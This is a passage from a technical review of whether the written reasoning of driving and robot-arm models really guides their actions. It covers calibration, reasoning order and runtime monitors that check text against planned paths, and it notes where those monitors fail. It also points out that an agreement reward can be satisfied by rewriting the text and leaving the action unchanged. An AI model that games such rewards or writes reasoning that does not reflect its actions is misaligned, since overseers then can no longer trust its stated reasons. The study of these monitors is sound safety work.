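| No reasoning before searches | 59 | 24 |
| No reasoning before visits | 66 | 29 |
| A smaller model, with reasoning, does the searches | 65 | 30 |
| A smaller model, with reasoning, does the visits | 58 | 23 |

Six questions is a small difference, but it is the same in both models. The last two rows fit the idea that searches benefit from computation written out as text, which a small model can do, while visits benefit from knowledge stored in a larger network. Log-probabilities of the agent's own actions can't establish such a difference in usefulness.

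*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) uses a similar score for a more modest purpose. It takes a reference action, removes the later reasoning and measures how far the action's likelihood drops. When the drop was larger, the agent was more likely to generate a different action on a new attempt, so the score is a reasonable measure of how much an action depends on the reasoning text.

#### Entropy as a signal for when to reason

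Reasoning can't remove more uncertainty than the policy starts with, so $I(A; Z \mid O)$ is at most $H(A \mid O)$. *HiRO-Nav* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) uses this starting entropy to decide when a simulated household robot should think. The robot first proposes a move without reasoning, and reasons only if the entropy of that proposal is above a threshold. About 30% of moves exceeded the threshold, often at turns into unseen rooms or near the target object.

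Before any reinforcement learning, the robot found its target in 59.5% of trials with the entropy rule, 49.5% when it never reasoned and 21.0% when it reasoned at every step. Constant reasoning is probably less harmful than the last figure suggests, because the robot's training examples of reasoning came only from high-entropy moves. When the robot reasoned on every fifth step, whatever the entropy, it succeeded in 60.0% of trials. The entropy rule therefore didn't improve success over this fixed schedule, but it used about half as many tokens.

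### Entropy along a chain of reasoning

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tracked uncertainty through solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the solutions. A third model, Qwen3-8B, read each one step by step, and after every step Guo measured how uncertain it was about the tokens of the answer:

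$$\hat H(Y \mid C_k) = -\frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} \sum_{v} p(v \mid C_k, y_{<t})\, \log p(v \mid C_k, y_{<t}).$$

$C_k$ is the question plus the first $k$ steps, $v$ runs over every token the model could produce, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the correct answer before position $t$. So the reading model receives the start of the correct answer when it predicts the rest.

Entropy fell steadily in solutions that ended correctly. In incorrect solutions, it stayed flat or rose on the harder subjects, while on the easier ones it sometimes fell but remained higher than in correct solutions. Guo suggests discarding solutions whose entropy doesn't fall.

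Guo describes the quantity as the information that reasoning adds about the correct answer. In Shannon's sense, reasoning adds no information about the answer to a mathematics problem, because the question fully determines it. The study found a fall in the uncertainty of Qwen3-8B, which has a limited ability to work out the answer, so it comes closer to measuring usable information. But usable information depends on log loss, which Guo's appendix also reports. Log loss on the correct answer levelled off as the reasoning went on. It didn't consistently separate right solutions from wrong ones, and was often lower for the wrong ones.

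That last result is odd because the reading model gave the correct answer more probability after reasoning that failed to reach it. Averaging over tokens may partly explain this. Harder problems can have longer answers, and most of a long formula is easy to predict once its beginning is given. The right and wrong solutions also came from different problems, so falling entropy may partly indicate that a question is easy. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same question would remove that difference.

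### Does reasoning make models overconfident?

A monitoring system might let a car act only when the action's probability is above some threshold. In the crosswalk example, a text that raises the probability of braking to 0.95 would pass a threshold of 0.9, even though the policy's average is 0.6. Whether such a threshold works depends on how well confidence after reasoning separates right choices from wrong ones.

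Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on vision-language models that answer questions about images. They scored each measure of confidence by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| | Accuracy | Ranking by the answer's probability | Ranking by agreement among ten answers |
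|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Version trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

Reasoning improved the answers but made their probabilities almost useless as a warning of errors. Welch and colleagues argue that the model settles on an answer in its reasoning before giving the final answer, so the final probability mostly reflects the model's agreement with its own text. To test this, they blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning for one set of open-ended questions and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

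Agreement among ten answers held up much better. Each answer follows a newly written text, so their agreement estimates the policy's average over texts, which is the average with the lower log loss in Jensen's inequality. But on pictures of cat and dog breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, agreement's ranking score fell from 0.525 to 0.264. Measuring agreement also takes ten pieces of reasoning for every decision, and a car nearing a crosswalk may not have time to write them unless it can do so in parallel.

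The confidence a model states in words is a different measure, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Lacombe and colleagues that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern across models. Stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of being right in five reasoning models, and 0.48 in the others. The reasoning models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, may differ from the others in much more than reasoning.

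*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that long reasoning locks a model into its first guess, but the evidence is thin. The test had 47 trick questions, and only one small model completed it at several reasoning lengths. That model's calibration error fell from 0.104 with the shortest reasoning to 0.015 with the longest. The paper also reports that the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. These figures contradict each other, because calibration error can't be smaller than the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy.

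Part of the disagreement may come from treating confidence as a single quantity. *CALIBER* (2026) asks a model for its confidence before and after reasoning and trains the two estimates separately. The first is how likely the model is to solve the question, averaged over its possible attempts, and the second is how likely the particular answer it reached is to be correct. In the crosswalk example, these correspond to the 0.6 before the text and the 0.95 or 0.25 after it.

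Training also affects whether a model declines questions it can't answer. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which includes unanswerable questions about videos, reasoning made one vision-language model decline such questions 4 to 13 percentage points more often, and another less often. When the six models tested answered anyway, 87% to 99% of their unsupported answers described something that wasn't in the video. A driving model with the same flaw could describe a clear road that wasn't in its input, and then become more certain that it should drive on.

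## Does reasoning lead to better actions in practice?

Reasoning has clearly improved the performance of several robot arms, but its effects on driving models have been mixed and mostly small. Much of the benefit comes from training on reasoning text, and some models keep nearly all of that benefit when they act without writing anything.

### Help for a weak model, a small cost for stronger ones

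*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, a September 2026 study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, tested whether the value of reasoning depends on how capable a model already is. It used three versions of a driving model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The weakest had only learned to connect images to words. The second had also trained on public driving data, and the third had then learned to recognise signs and markings for parking and low-speed driving.

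Each version was trained on two tasks, with and without reasoning text. In the navigation task, the model receives a view of an underground car park and outputs a command such as "turn right" to reach the exit or a lift. In the path task, it plans five waypoints towards a target such as a parked silver SUV.

| Starting version | Navigation F1, no text | Navigation F1, with text | Path ADE, no text | Path ADE, with text |
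|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and words only | 63.73% | 68.89% | 2.23 m | 1.95 m |
| Plus driving data | 70.40% | 69.13% | 1.75 m | 1.87 m |
| Plus signs and markings | 73.49% | 72.14% | 1.82 m | 1.83 m |

Reasoning raised the weakest version's F1 by 5.2 points and lowered the F1 of the other two by about 1.3 points each. Similarly, reasoning hurt paths most in the version whose paths were best before reasoning, at 1.75 metres.

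The losses are less certain than the gain. The navigation test has about 5,000 questions, so if F1 behaves roughly like accuracy, each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. A drop of 1.3 points could be partly due to chance, though it appeared in both stronger versions. Three versions of one model are also too few to establish a general rule about capability.

### What false text did

The researchers then replaced the strongest version's reasoning with a fixed passage that ended by telling the car to turn right, whatever the scene showed. F1 fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. In the path task, a fixed passage about steering towards a silver SUV raised the ADE only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. ADE measures error against the reference path, so the plans may have changed by more than this increase suggests.

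In a second test, they kept the model's own text and changed only its direction words. F1 was 16.80% and the ADE was 1.88 metres. They concluded that the model follows its reasoning and doesn't merely match words. But the altered text still stated the wrong answer. In one example, the text cites a left-turn sign for the lift but ends with a decision to turn right. A model that copied the last direction in the text would fail in the same way. The test therefore shows that the written conclusion controls the command, but not that the analysis before it does.

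Copying would also explain why the two tasks differ so much. A navigation command is about three tokens long, and the text usually contains it. For a path, the text might contain only a steering direction such as "right-front", so the model still has to work out five pairs of coordinates from the images.

### How much the right decision depends on the text

The study measures dependence on text with what it calls the reasoning conditional contribution. With $a^\star$ for the right decision, $z$ for the model's text and $\tilde z$ for meaningless padding of the same length, it is

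$$c_{\text{text}} = \log p(a^\star \mid o, z) - \log p(a^\star \mid o, \tilde z),$$

averaged over the test set. A positive value means that the text makes the right decision more likely. The strongest version scored 1.81 for navigation commands and 0.09 for paths. With natural logarithms, the text multiplied the probability of the right command by about 6 in a typical case, and that of the right path by only 1.1.

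A similar score for images, which compares the real picture with a black frame, was 0.25 for navigation and 0.48 for paths. The cameras can still matter for navigation despite the low score, because the model wrote its text from what they showed.

A model's text can contribute a lot to its choice of command without providing a large benefit. Suppose a model gives the right command a probability of 0.73 after its own text and 0.12 after padding. Its contribution score is $\log(0.73/0.12) \approx 1.81$. A second model that never trained on text might give the same command a probability of 0.80, so a car would do better with the second model.

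The study's navigation results follow this pattern. The model with a contribution of 1.81 reached an F1 of 72.14%, while the one trained without text reached 73.49%. Padding shows how a model performs when it loses text it has learned to rely on, but not how well it would have performed if it had learned to act without that text. Padding may also hurt performance because the model has never had to act on it, as filler text did in earlier tests.

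### Acting first and explaining afterwards

The Li Auto researchers also trained a version that gives its decision before its reasoning. They call the usual order think-then-act and the reverse decide-then-explain. The reversed order splits the joint probability the other way:

$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(a \mid o)\; p(z \mid o, a).$$

Here the action already exists when the model starts to write, so the text can't influence it. The zeros in the paper's tables for the text's contribution therefore follow from the design and are not a finding.

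Giving the command before the reasoning produced the best navigation score, an F1 of 74.50%. The average displacement error was 1.80 metres, slightly better than the 1.83 with reasoning first and the 1.82 with no reasoning. The command is also ready sooner, after 3 tokens instead of about 133, because the model doesn't have to write the reasoning first, which averages 130 tokens.

The comparison mixes two changes, because the models differed in both training and testing. A model that learns to reason first is trained to predict the decision from the images and a reference text that often contains the answer, while a model that learns to act first has to predict it without that text. According to the abstract, the paper tests a model trained in one order and run in the other, but the results tables don't include this test.

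The closest available test uses a hybrid model, which researchers trained on equal numbers of reasoning-first and action-first examples. Its F1 was 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it acted first. The network was the same both times, so the 2.3-point gap came from the order alone. Two general-purpose video models, with no retraining, also answered questions about videos 1 to 4 points more accurately when they gave the answer before the reasoning.

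A likely cause is that a model trained only on correct text has not learned to handle its own mistakes, which is the problem Hu and Clune encountered with teacher forcing.

The hybrid also shows that performance is only loosely connected to how much a model depends on its written reasoning. When the hybrid reasoned first, its text contributed 0.31, compared with 1.81 for the model that always reasoned first, but its F1 was only 0.4 points lower.

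### Better text recovers the loss

The original reasoning texts were wordy. They mentioned an average of 4.2 things irrelevant to the task, and 85% included generic safety advice. An improved version used rules to identify which signs and markings led to each decision, then used a language model to turn that logic into short sentences. The new texts were about 42% shorter, contained no generic safety advice and averaged 0.3 irrelevant items each.

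When the model wrote the improved reasoning before acting, its F1 score rose from 72.14% to 73.85%, slightly above that of the model without reasoning. Its average displacement error (ADE) fell to 1.74 metres, lower than that of both the model without reasoning and the model that acted before reasoning.

The study still recommends putting the action before the reasoning, partly because good reasoning text takes a lot of resources to produce. Its navigation results support this advice better than its path results do. The experiment compared improved text before the action with original text after it, so it doesn't show which order would work better if both used the improved text. In the paper's example, the improved text also leaves out the sentence that states the decision, so the model has less to copy.

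### Keeping the reasoning that predicts the expert

The Li Auto researchers needed rules for what good reasoning should contain. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's probabilities instead. Its method, R&B-EnCoRe, starts with recordings of experts and several kinds of reasoning about each recording. For robot arms there are seven kinds, including a plan, a list of visible objects, the current subtask and a short movement phrase.

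The method has three steps:

1. Make training texts by leaving out kinds of reasoning at random, then train one network in two roles. As a policy, it writes reasoning and then acts. As an explainer, it sees the expert's action and writes reasoning that could have led to it.
2. For each recording, have the explainer write several candidate texts. Give each one a weight, and select one with a probability proportional to its weight.
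3. Go back to the original pretrained model and train it on the selected texts to get the final policy.

With $a^\star$ now standing for the expert's action, $p$ for the policy and $q$ for the explainer, the weight of a text is

$$w(z) = \frac{p(z \mid o)\; p(a^\star \mid o, z)}{q(z \mid o, a^\star)}.$$

The second factor rewards text that makes the expert's action likely. The rest of the formula corrects for hindsight, because the explainer sees that action and can write text that the policy would rarely generate without seeing it.

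Suppose the expert braked at the crosswalk and the explainer wrote three candidate explanations. Real probabilities would be far smaller than the invented ones here, but only the ratios between the weights matter.

| Candidate text | $p(z \mid o)$ | $p(a^\star \mid o, z)$ | $q(z \mid o, a^\star)$ | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are shops on the left." | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 32% |
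| "A pedestrian is waiting to cross." | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.540 | 58% |
| "A hidden child is about to run out." | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.095 | 10% |

The third text predicts braking best but gets the lowest weight, because the policy would rarely write it from the images alone. The sentence about shops still has a 32% chance of being selected, so the method changes the mix of texts but doesn't remove every poor one.

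#### Information benefit

To score a whole kind of reasoning, such as object lists, Ganai and colleagues define its information benefit. Let $p_R$ be the policy's action probabilities averaged over texts that include kind $R$, and $p_{\neg R}$ the same average over texts that leave it out. Then

$$\Delta I_R = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, p_{\neg R}) - D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, p_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_R(a^\star \mid o)}{p_{\neg R}(a^\star \mid o)}\right].$$

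The benefit of including $R$ equals the average fall in log loss on the expert's action, and it is positive if $R$ brings the policy closer to the expert. Ganai and colleagues prove that comparing the average weights of texts with and without $R$ gives the same quantity if both roles of the network include $R$ as often as the training texts did.

With many candidates, selection multiplies the odds that a text includes $R$ by the ratio inside the logarithm. For example, if 80% of the starting texts include a movement phrase, the odds are 4 to 1. If the expert's action has a probability of 0.6 with the phrase and 0.5 without it, selection raises the odds to 4.8 to 1, so about 83% of the selected texts include the phrase.

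If the network had learned its training data perfectly, no kind of reasoning would have any benefit, because the researchers left kinds out at random, regardless of what the expert did. Any benefit must come from the limits of the real network, which predicts better when given some texts than others. The method therefore measures something close to usable information and doesn't separately check whether a text is true.

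As a test, the researchers added subjective weather descriptions to half of a navigation model's starting reasoning texts. Of the texts the method selected, 36.7% included these descriptions. If the descriptions had no effect, their share should have stayed at 50%, so they seem to have been slightly harmful, and the method removed only some of them.

#### Gains over which baseline?

The paper's headline gains are 28% in manipulation success, 101% in a navigation score and 21% fewer collisions. All three compare the selected reasoning with a model that always uses every kind of reasoning. The results also include a model without reasoning and one trained on random selections:

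| Test | No reasoning | Every kind | Random selection | R&B-EnCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, success | 75.9% | 78.6% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| Real arm, success over 117 trials | 53.0% | 63.2% | 61.5% | 80.3% |
| Driving, plans with a collision | 0.49% | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.30% |
| Driving, average path error | 0.72 m | 0.73 m | 0.72 m | 0.68 m |

On the real arm, the selected reasoning produced 27% more successes than using every kind of reasoning and 52% more than using none. In simulation, it beat using every kind by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance in 1,800 trials. Collisions fell by 39% compared with no reasoning, but that is only about two fewer per thousand plans.

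The navigation score rose from 19.6 to 39.4. A path that matches the expert's scores 100, and a straight line down the middle of the picture scores 0. Scores can also be far below zero (an untrained model got −260), so doubling a score means little, and a gain of about 20 points describes the result better than a 101% increase.

Much of the method's effect may come from removing irrelevant objects from the reasoning. Ganai and colleagues trained the simulated arm with object lists as its only reasoning. Listing everything in view gave 76.1% success, hardly better than no reasoning, while selected lists gave 80.3%. Selection raised the share of lists that named only task-relevant objects from 0.03% to 25%.

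### Why does training on reasoning help?

Reasoning text could improve a model's actions in at least three ways. It may teach the model to represent the useful parts of a scene internally. It may make learning easier by letting the model first learn how a phrase such as "move left" relates to a movement. Or the extra tokens may simply give the model more computation before it acts.

In their 2025 study of training strategies, Chen and colleagues built versions of one robot-arm model to separate these explanations. They ran each version 13,500 times on 90 simulated tasks, some with moved objects or added distractions:

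| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 67.4% |
| Learns to reason before acting, and does so in tests | 76.6% |
| Same, but with reasoning missing from some training examples and all tests | 76.4% |
| Learns to write reasoning first, then learns to act without it | 72.8% |
| Learns to reason and to act at the same time, in separate examples | 69.3% |
| Reads reasoning in training but never learns to write it | 70.3% |
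| Has 100 to 300 empty tokens instead of reasoning | 63.4% to 63.9% |

The last row counts against the computation explanation. Empty tokens gave the model more steps to compute with, but it did worse than with no reasoning. Rows of dots had not helped Lanham and colleagues' language model either. The arm's model has only about a billion parameters, so the result might not hold for larger models.

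Better internal representations explain part of the gain. A model that first learned to write reasoning and then learned to act without it improved by 5.4 points. Learning both at once helped much less. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model trained this way stores the two skills separately, so what it learns about the scene never reaches the part that acts.

The evidence that reasoning helps by making actions easier to learn is weaker. Training the model to read the reasoning as a temporary aid, but not to write it, added 2.9 points. Gains were largest when the model learned to write the reasoning and to act on it in the same examples.

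The size of the benefit isn't settled, even on one benchmark. On the standard form of these tasks, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning raised the success rate from 82.0% to 90.8%. Ganai and colleagues used the same family of small models and found a smaller rise, from 75.9% to 78.6%. They say they couldn't check what caused the difference because they didn't have access to the earlier code and models.

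### Writing the text while acting

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, an arm that had trained on reasoning did almost equally well whether or not it wrote any during the test. Their real arm was different:

| Training | In tests | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Acts directly | 50.5% |
| Reasoning and actions together, with reasoning sometimes missing | Acts directly | 60.4% |
| Reasoning first, then actions | Acts directly | 69.4% |
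| Reasoning before each action | Writes, then acts | 77.5% |

Training on reasoning added 10 to 19 points here, and writing out the reasoning during the task added another 8 to 17. Each figure comes from about 111 trials and has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the 8-point gain could be chance, but the 17-point gain probably isn't. Without written reasoning, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 90 simulated tasks are so repetitive that the model can memorise the reasoning, whereas the real tests included unfamiliar objects.

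Writing out reasoning also slows down a real robot. Chen and colleagues' arm could choose about one action per second when it reasoned, even on a faster processor, and three or more when it didn't. When Ganai and colleagues' arm wrote every kind of reasoning, each step took over five seconds, and objects often slipped from the gripper during that time. Writing only selected reasoning cut each step to about three seconds.

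In all the real-arm trials in Ganai and colleagues' table, the model acted without writing out its reasoning. The rise from 53.0% to 80.3% therefore comes from training on selected reasoning, and the trials did not test whether a person could steer the arm by editing its text. The comparison with the model trained on every kind of reasoning is a little less well controlled, because that model needed extra training before it could act without writing.

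*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* also includes a robot-arm test. The success rate was 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% when the reasoning came before the action and 69.2% when the action came first. The gap between the two orders is small for a test with about 900 trials of each. The researchers discarded trials in which the arm never moved, which could have hidden some failures.

#### Noisy text and larger datasets

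*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (June 2026) found that the type of reasoning text used in training affects performance even when the model doesn't write it during the task. The study used almost a million robot recordings with automatically generated reasoning. The labeling software often placed object boxes and gripper positions inconsistently in nearly identical frames. Training on a large set of these labels lowered success on a difficult benchmark by 6.1 points for object boxes and 5.6 points for gripper positions. When the researchers left the reasoning out of half the training examples, the losses shrank to about 1 point each.

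Pre-training on more reasoning data did not reliably help a model that wrote text and then action tokens. Adding one dataset gave small gains, but adding four left success 2 to 4 points lower on most tests than with no such pre-training. The researchers attribute this to errors in the text that carry over into the actions. But every version in this comparison trained on reasoning, so the mix of robots and tasks could be responsible instead.

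Their final model, ERVLA, trains on reasoning text but doesn't write any when it produces movements. It succeeded in 86.9% of trials on a benchmark with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, compared with 70.8% for the same design trained without reasoning. This large benefit depended on a component that learns to propose and score candidate movements. When the researchers removed that component but kept the reasoning, success fell to 61.9%, below the version trained without reasoning.

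#### A null result in driving

The evidence of a training benefit is weaker for driving. For *CORAL*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Shi (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on rare and dangerous driving scenes, once with reasoning text and once without. The version with reasoning learned faster and reached a lower training loss. However, that loss may include the reasoning text, some of which is easy to predict, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better driving.

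Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, with a score based on human ratings of trajectories as the reward. On the test set, the model with reasoning scored 7.96 and the model without it scored 7.97. Song and colleagues had also found no difference, in their case after imitation training. In Shi's experiment, reinforcement learning may have closed an earlier gap, because it trained both versions directly on the score used in the test.

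## Can training or runtime checks make the reasoning dependable?

Runtime checks can catch many actions that contradict the written reasoning, and training can make such contradictions rarer. But both mostly address whether the text and the action agree, so they can miss cases where the model drives according to a false sentence, or where it writes a suitable sentence but drives from the images alone.

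### Comparing the text with the planned path

A runtime monitor compares the model's text with its planned path and raises an alarm if they conflict. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built three monitors for Alpamayo 1.5 and tested them on recorded plans from a simulator that reconstructs real drives.

The simplest monitor translates the text and the path into labels from the same list, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate". It labels the text using a dictionary of 200 phrases, and the path using thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature. It accepts a plan only if every label from the text also appears among the path's labels, in the same order.

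The second monitor uses a language model as a judge, because it can recognise wordings that the dictionary lacks. The judge receives the text and one point of the path every 0.8 seconds, including the position, speed and acceleration at that point. It scores how well the path matches the text on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

Those points contain no lanes, crosswalks or other cars, but driving text often refers to them. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The judge wrongly flagged a mismatch because the road bent right. Relative to the centre of its lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text described. Bends cause the same problem for Manalu and colleagues' comparison of stated directions with endpoints.

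The third monitor therefore adds the lanes. It uses a detailed map to find the routes the car could take and calculates $e_{k,j}$, the sideways distance of path point $k$ from the centre of route $j$. It then selects the route that the path follows most closely,

$$j^\star = \arg\min_j \sum_k e_{k,j}^2,$$

and gives the judge the distances from that route along with the original points. This choice has a drawback. If a car wrongly turns right at a junction, the monitor will select the right-turn route, and the car will seem well centred in its lane. The judge also receives the change in heading, which should expose most errors of this kind.

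#### Detection and false alarms

The researchers collected 150 pairs of text and path, and annotators first checked the text alone. They rejected a third of the texts, mostly for claims about the scene that the camera images didn't support. Of the 100 remaining pairs, they judged 26 inconsistent. The monitors' results on those 100 were:

| Monitor and judge | Inconsistent plans caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 consistent plans | Median time |
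|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 9 (35%) | 13 (18%) | 0.002 s |
| Path points, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 (69%) | 15 (20%) | not measured |
| Points and lanes, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 (81%) | 4 (5%) | not measured |
| Points and lanes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 (81%) | 7 (9%) | 3.75 s |
| Points and lanes, Jev 1.14 | 23 (88%) | 22 (30%) | 0.10 s |

Adding lanes reduced false alarms for all four judges tested. The lane version also used different scoring instructions and examples, so the lanes may not explain the whole improvement.

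Alpamayo 1.5 produces ten plans per second. Of the judges the group timed, only Jev comes close to that speed. It computes a probability for each score instead of writing an answer. If Jev's 30% false-alarm rate held in ordinary driving, it would raise about three false alarms every second. DeepSeek is more accurate, but a car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 37 metres before DeepSeek answered.

Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but misses more inconsistent plans. With a small Qwen judge, this rule raised the share of alarms that were right from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of inconsistent plans caught from 88% to 60%.

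Alarms would also be less reliable if inconsistent plans were rarer than in this test. Suppose only 5% of plans contradict their text. Even with the best monitor, the share of alarms that are right would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.81}{0.05 \times 0.81 + 0.95 \times 0.054} \approx 0.44,$$

compared with 84% in the test.

#### Unsafe plans that pass

Plans that didn't match their text were more often unsafe. Seven of the 26 inconsistent plans were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. The best monitor flagged all seven, along with 18 of the 91 safe plans. It missed the other two unsafe plans because they matched their text. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, five matched their text.

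These results leave out the plans with unreliable text, which included eight of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set. On the road, no annotator would remove such plans. In one rejected example, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should keep its distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, but the vehicle was in the next lane. If the car slowed down for that vehicle, it would still pass a consistency check, because its action would match the text.

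A monitor of this kind would also approve most of ORION's plans, even though the meaning of ORION's text has almost no effect on its path.

### Choosing an action that fits the plan

*Do What You Say* goes further than a monitor by looking for an action that matches the text. The model controlling a simulated robot arm writes the arm's next step, such as picking up the soup, and then proposes ten action sequences. A simulator runs each one forward until the model would next stop to reason. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the arm carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

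On familiar tasks, the method succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. With a different camera position and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, at least 17 percentage points more than any other method compared. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, so most failures had come from the movements, and this method could fix those failures.

More samples help only up to a point. Suppose each sequence has a 20% chance of carrying out the written step, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten does so is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. But if GPT-4o accepts 95% of good sequences and 10% of bad ones, the share of accepted sequences that are good is

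$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.10} \approx 0.70.$$

Sampling more sequences makes it more likely that one will pass, but does not change the 70% figure. The researchers also saw diminishing returns, which they attribute to GPT-4o's errors and to batches with no workable sequence.

These results are optimistic because the researchers predicted each outcome with copies of the simulated environment in which the arm was working, so the predictions were close to perfect. A real robot would need a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings, and either would add errors.

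This method lets the text influence the action because GPT-4o selects a sequence by comparing it with the text. A different plan would lead to a different choice whenever one of the ten sequences fits it. This also makes a false plan more harmful. If the operator wants the soup but the model writes "cream cheese", GPT-4o should reject every sequence that picks up the soup. TRUST addresses false plans by correcting the text as the model writes it.

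GPT-4o also receives only the trial's first image and the predicted last one, so a sequence that reaches the goal by a dangerous route could pass.

### Keeping a valid plan

A language model that reasons at length can write a good plan and later replace it with a bad one. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, look for valid plans while the model is still reasoning. Their method has four steps:

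1. Software pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction.
2. On a temporary branch, the same model writes out the action sequence that its reasoning implies so far.
3. A formal checker determines whether this sequence is valid, safe but incomplete, or in breach of a rule.
4. If the plan is valid, the software stops the reasoning and returns it. If the plan is incomplete, the model continues. If it breaks a rule, the software inserts an explanation of the error, and after three checks with the same error it asks the model to rethink the whole plan.

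The researchers tested three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 500 planning puzzles written in PDDL:

| Model size | Ordinary reasoning | Stopping at the first valid plan | All of SafeInferCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10.4% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| 14 billion | 54.8% | 60.0% | 78.2% |
| 32 billion | 82.8% | 88.6% | 93.2% |

With ordinary reasoning, the largest model failed on 86 puzzles, but it had already written a valid plan for 29 of them. Keeping those 29 plans accounts for the entire rise in its success rate from 82.8% to 88.6%. But 27 of the 29 were lift-scheduling puzzles, so the model may rarely lose a valid plan on other kinds of puzzle. For the middle-sized model, most of the improvement came from the error messages.

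The checker can enforce only the rules and goal in its formal description. If the description leaves out a pedestrian, a plan that drives straight over the crosswalk can still pass the check. Whether the written reasoning caused the plan matters less here, because the plan's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced.

Converting free text into a plan adds another source of error. The sequences written on the temporary branch matched a human reading of the reasoning at 112 of 128 points. At the other 16, the checker would have assessed a sequence that the reasoning didn't imply.

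A classical planner solved all 500 puzzles, so the method makes the most sense for tasks that have a checker but no ready-made planner. In one such task, a household simulation, it raised the largest model's success rate from 34% to 52%. On the PDDL puzzles, that model took an average of 130 seconds per problem, about as long as without the checks. That may be fast enough for a robot that plans before it moves, but it is far too slow for a car nearing a crosswalk.

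### Alpamayo's reward for agreement

Training can reduce mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its actions before a monitor has to catch them. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* first makes the text easier to compare with the car's motion. Each labelled driving clip has at most one speed decision and one steering decision, from a fixed list of 15 that includes "yield" and "lane change". Software also labels the car's motion ten times per second with simpler actions such as "gentle decelerate". In these simpler labels, a left lane change might be steering left, briefly steering right and then going straight.

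*Training Cars to Reason*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes three parts of the reward that NVIDIA used in reinforcement learning. The first uses another model to grade how well the text matches reference reasoning. The second uses simple rules to score how well the text matches the action. The third scores the path, including its distance from the reference path, collisions and smoothness.

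The finished model had close encounters with other vehicles in 11% of 75 simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a version trained without reasoning data. That comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding agreement.

The label-matching monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* is a reconstruction of NVIDIA's rules, so its errors suggest how noisy such a reward might be. It accepted 82% of the consistent plans and 65% of the inconsistent ones, so a reward based on it would go to consistent plans only 17 percentage points more often. NVIDIA's own rules may well be better. But Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning to improve consistency, still contradicted its text in 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable text.

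A policy can earn a reward for agreement between its written reasoning and its plan by changing either one. If the model writes "yield" at a crosswalk but plans to keep the car's speed, training can remove the contradiction by making the car brake or by making the model write "keep speed". The agreement reward favours neither, so the result depends on the other parts of the reward.

### Pinocchio: a critic with five checks

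Foutter and colleagues first asked whether reinforcement learning improves the reasoning as well as the driving. They compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 driving scenes, one trained only by imitation and the other also trained with reinforcement learning. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the two responses differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. They then checked which model's path had the lower error.

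Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably in scenes where it also improved the text. But it still helped where the texts from before and after training were similar in quality and both wrong about the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the earlier text. Better text was therefore only weakly linked to better paths, and splitting 200 scenes into so many groups leaves little evidence in each.

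They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to critique the reasoning. It performs the five consistency checks described earlier, from whether the description fits the scene to whether the path fits the justification.

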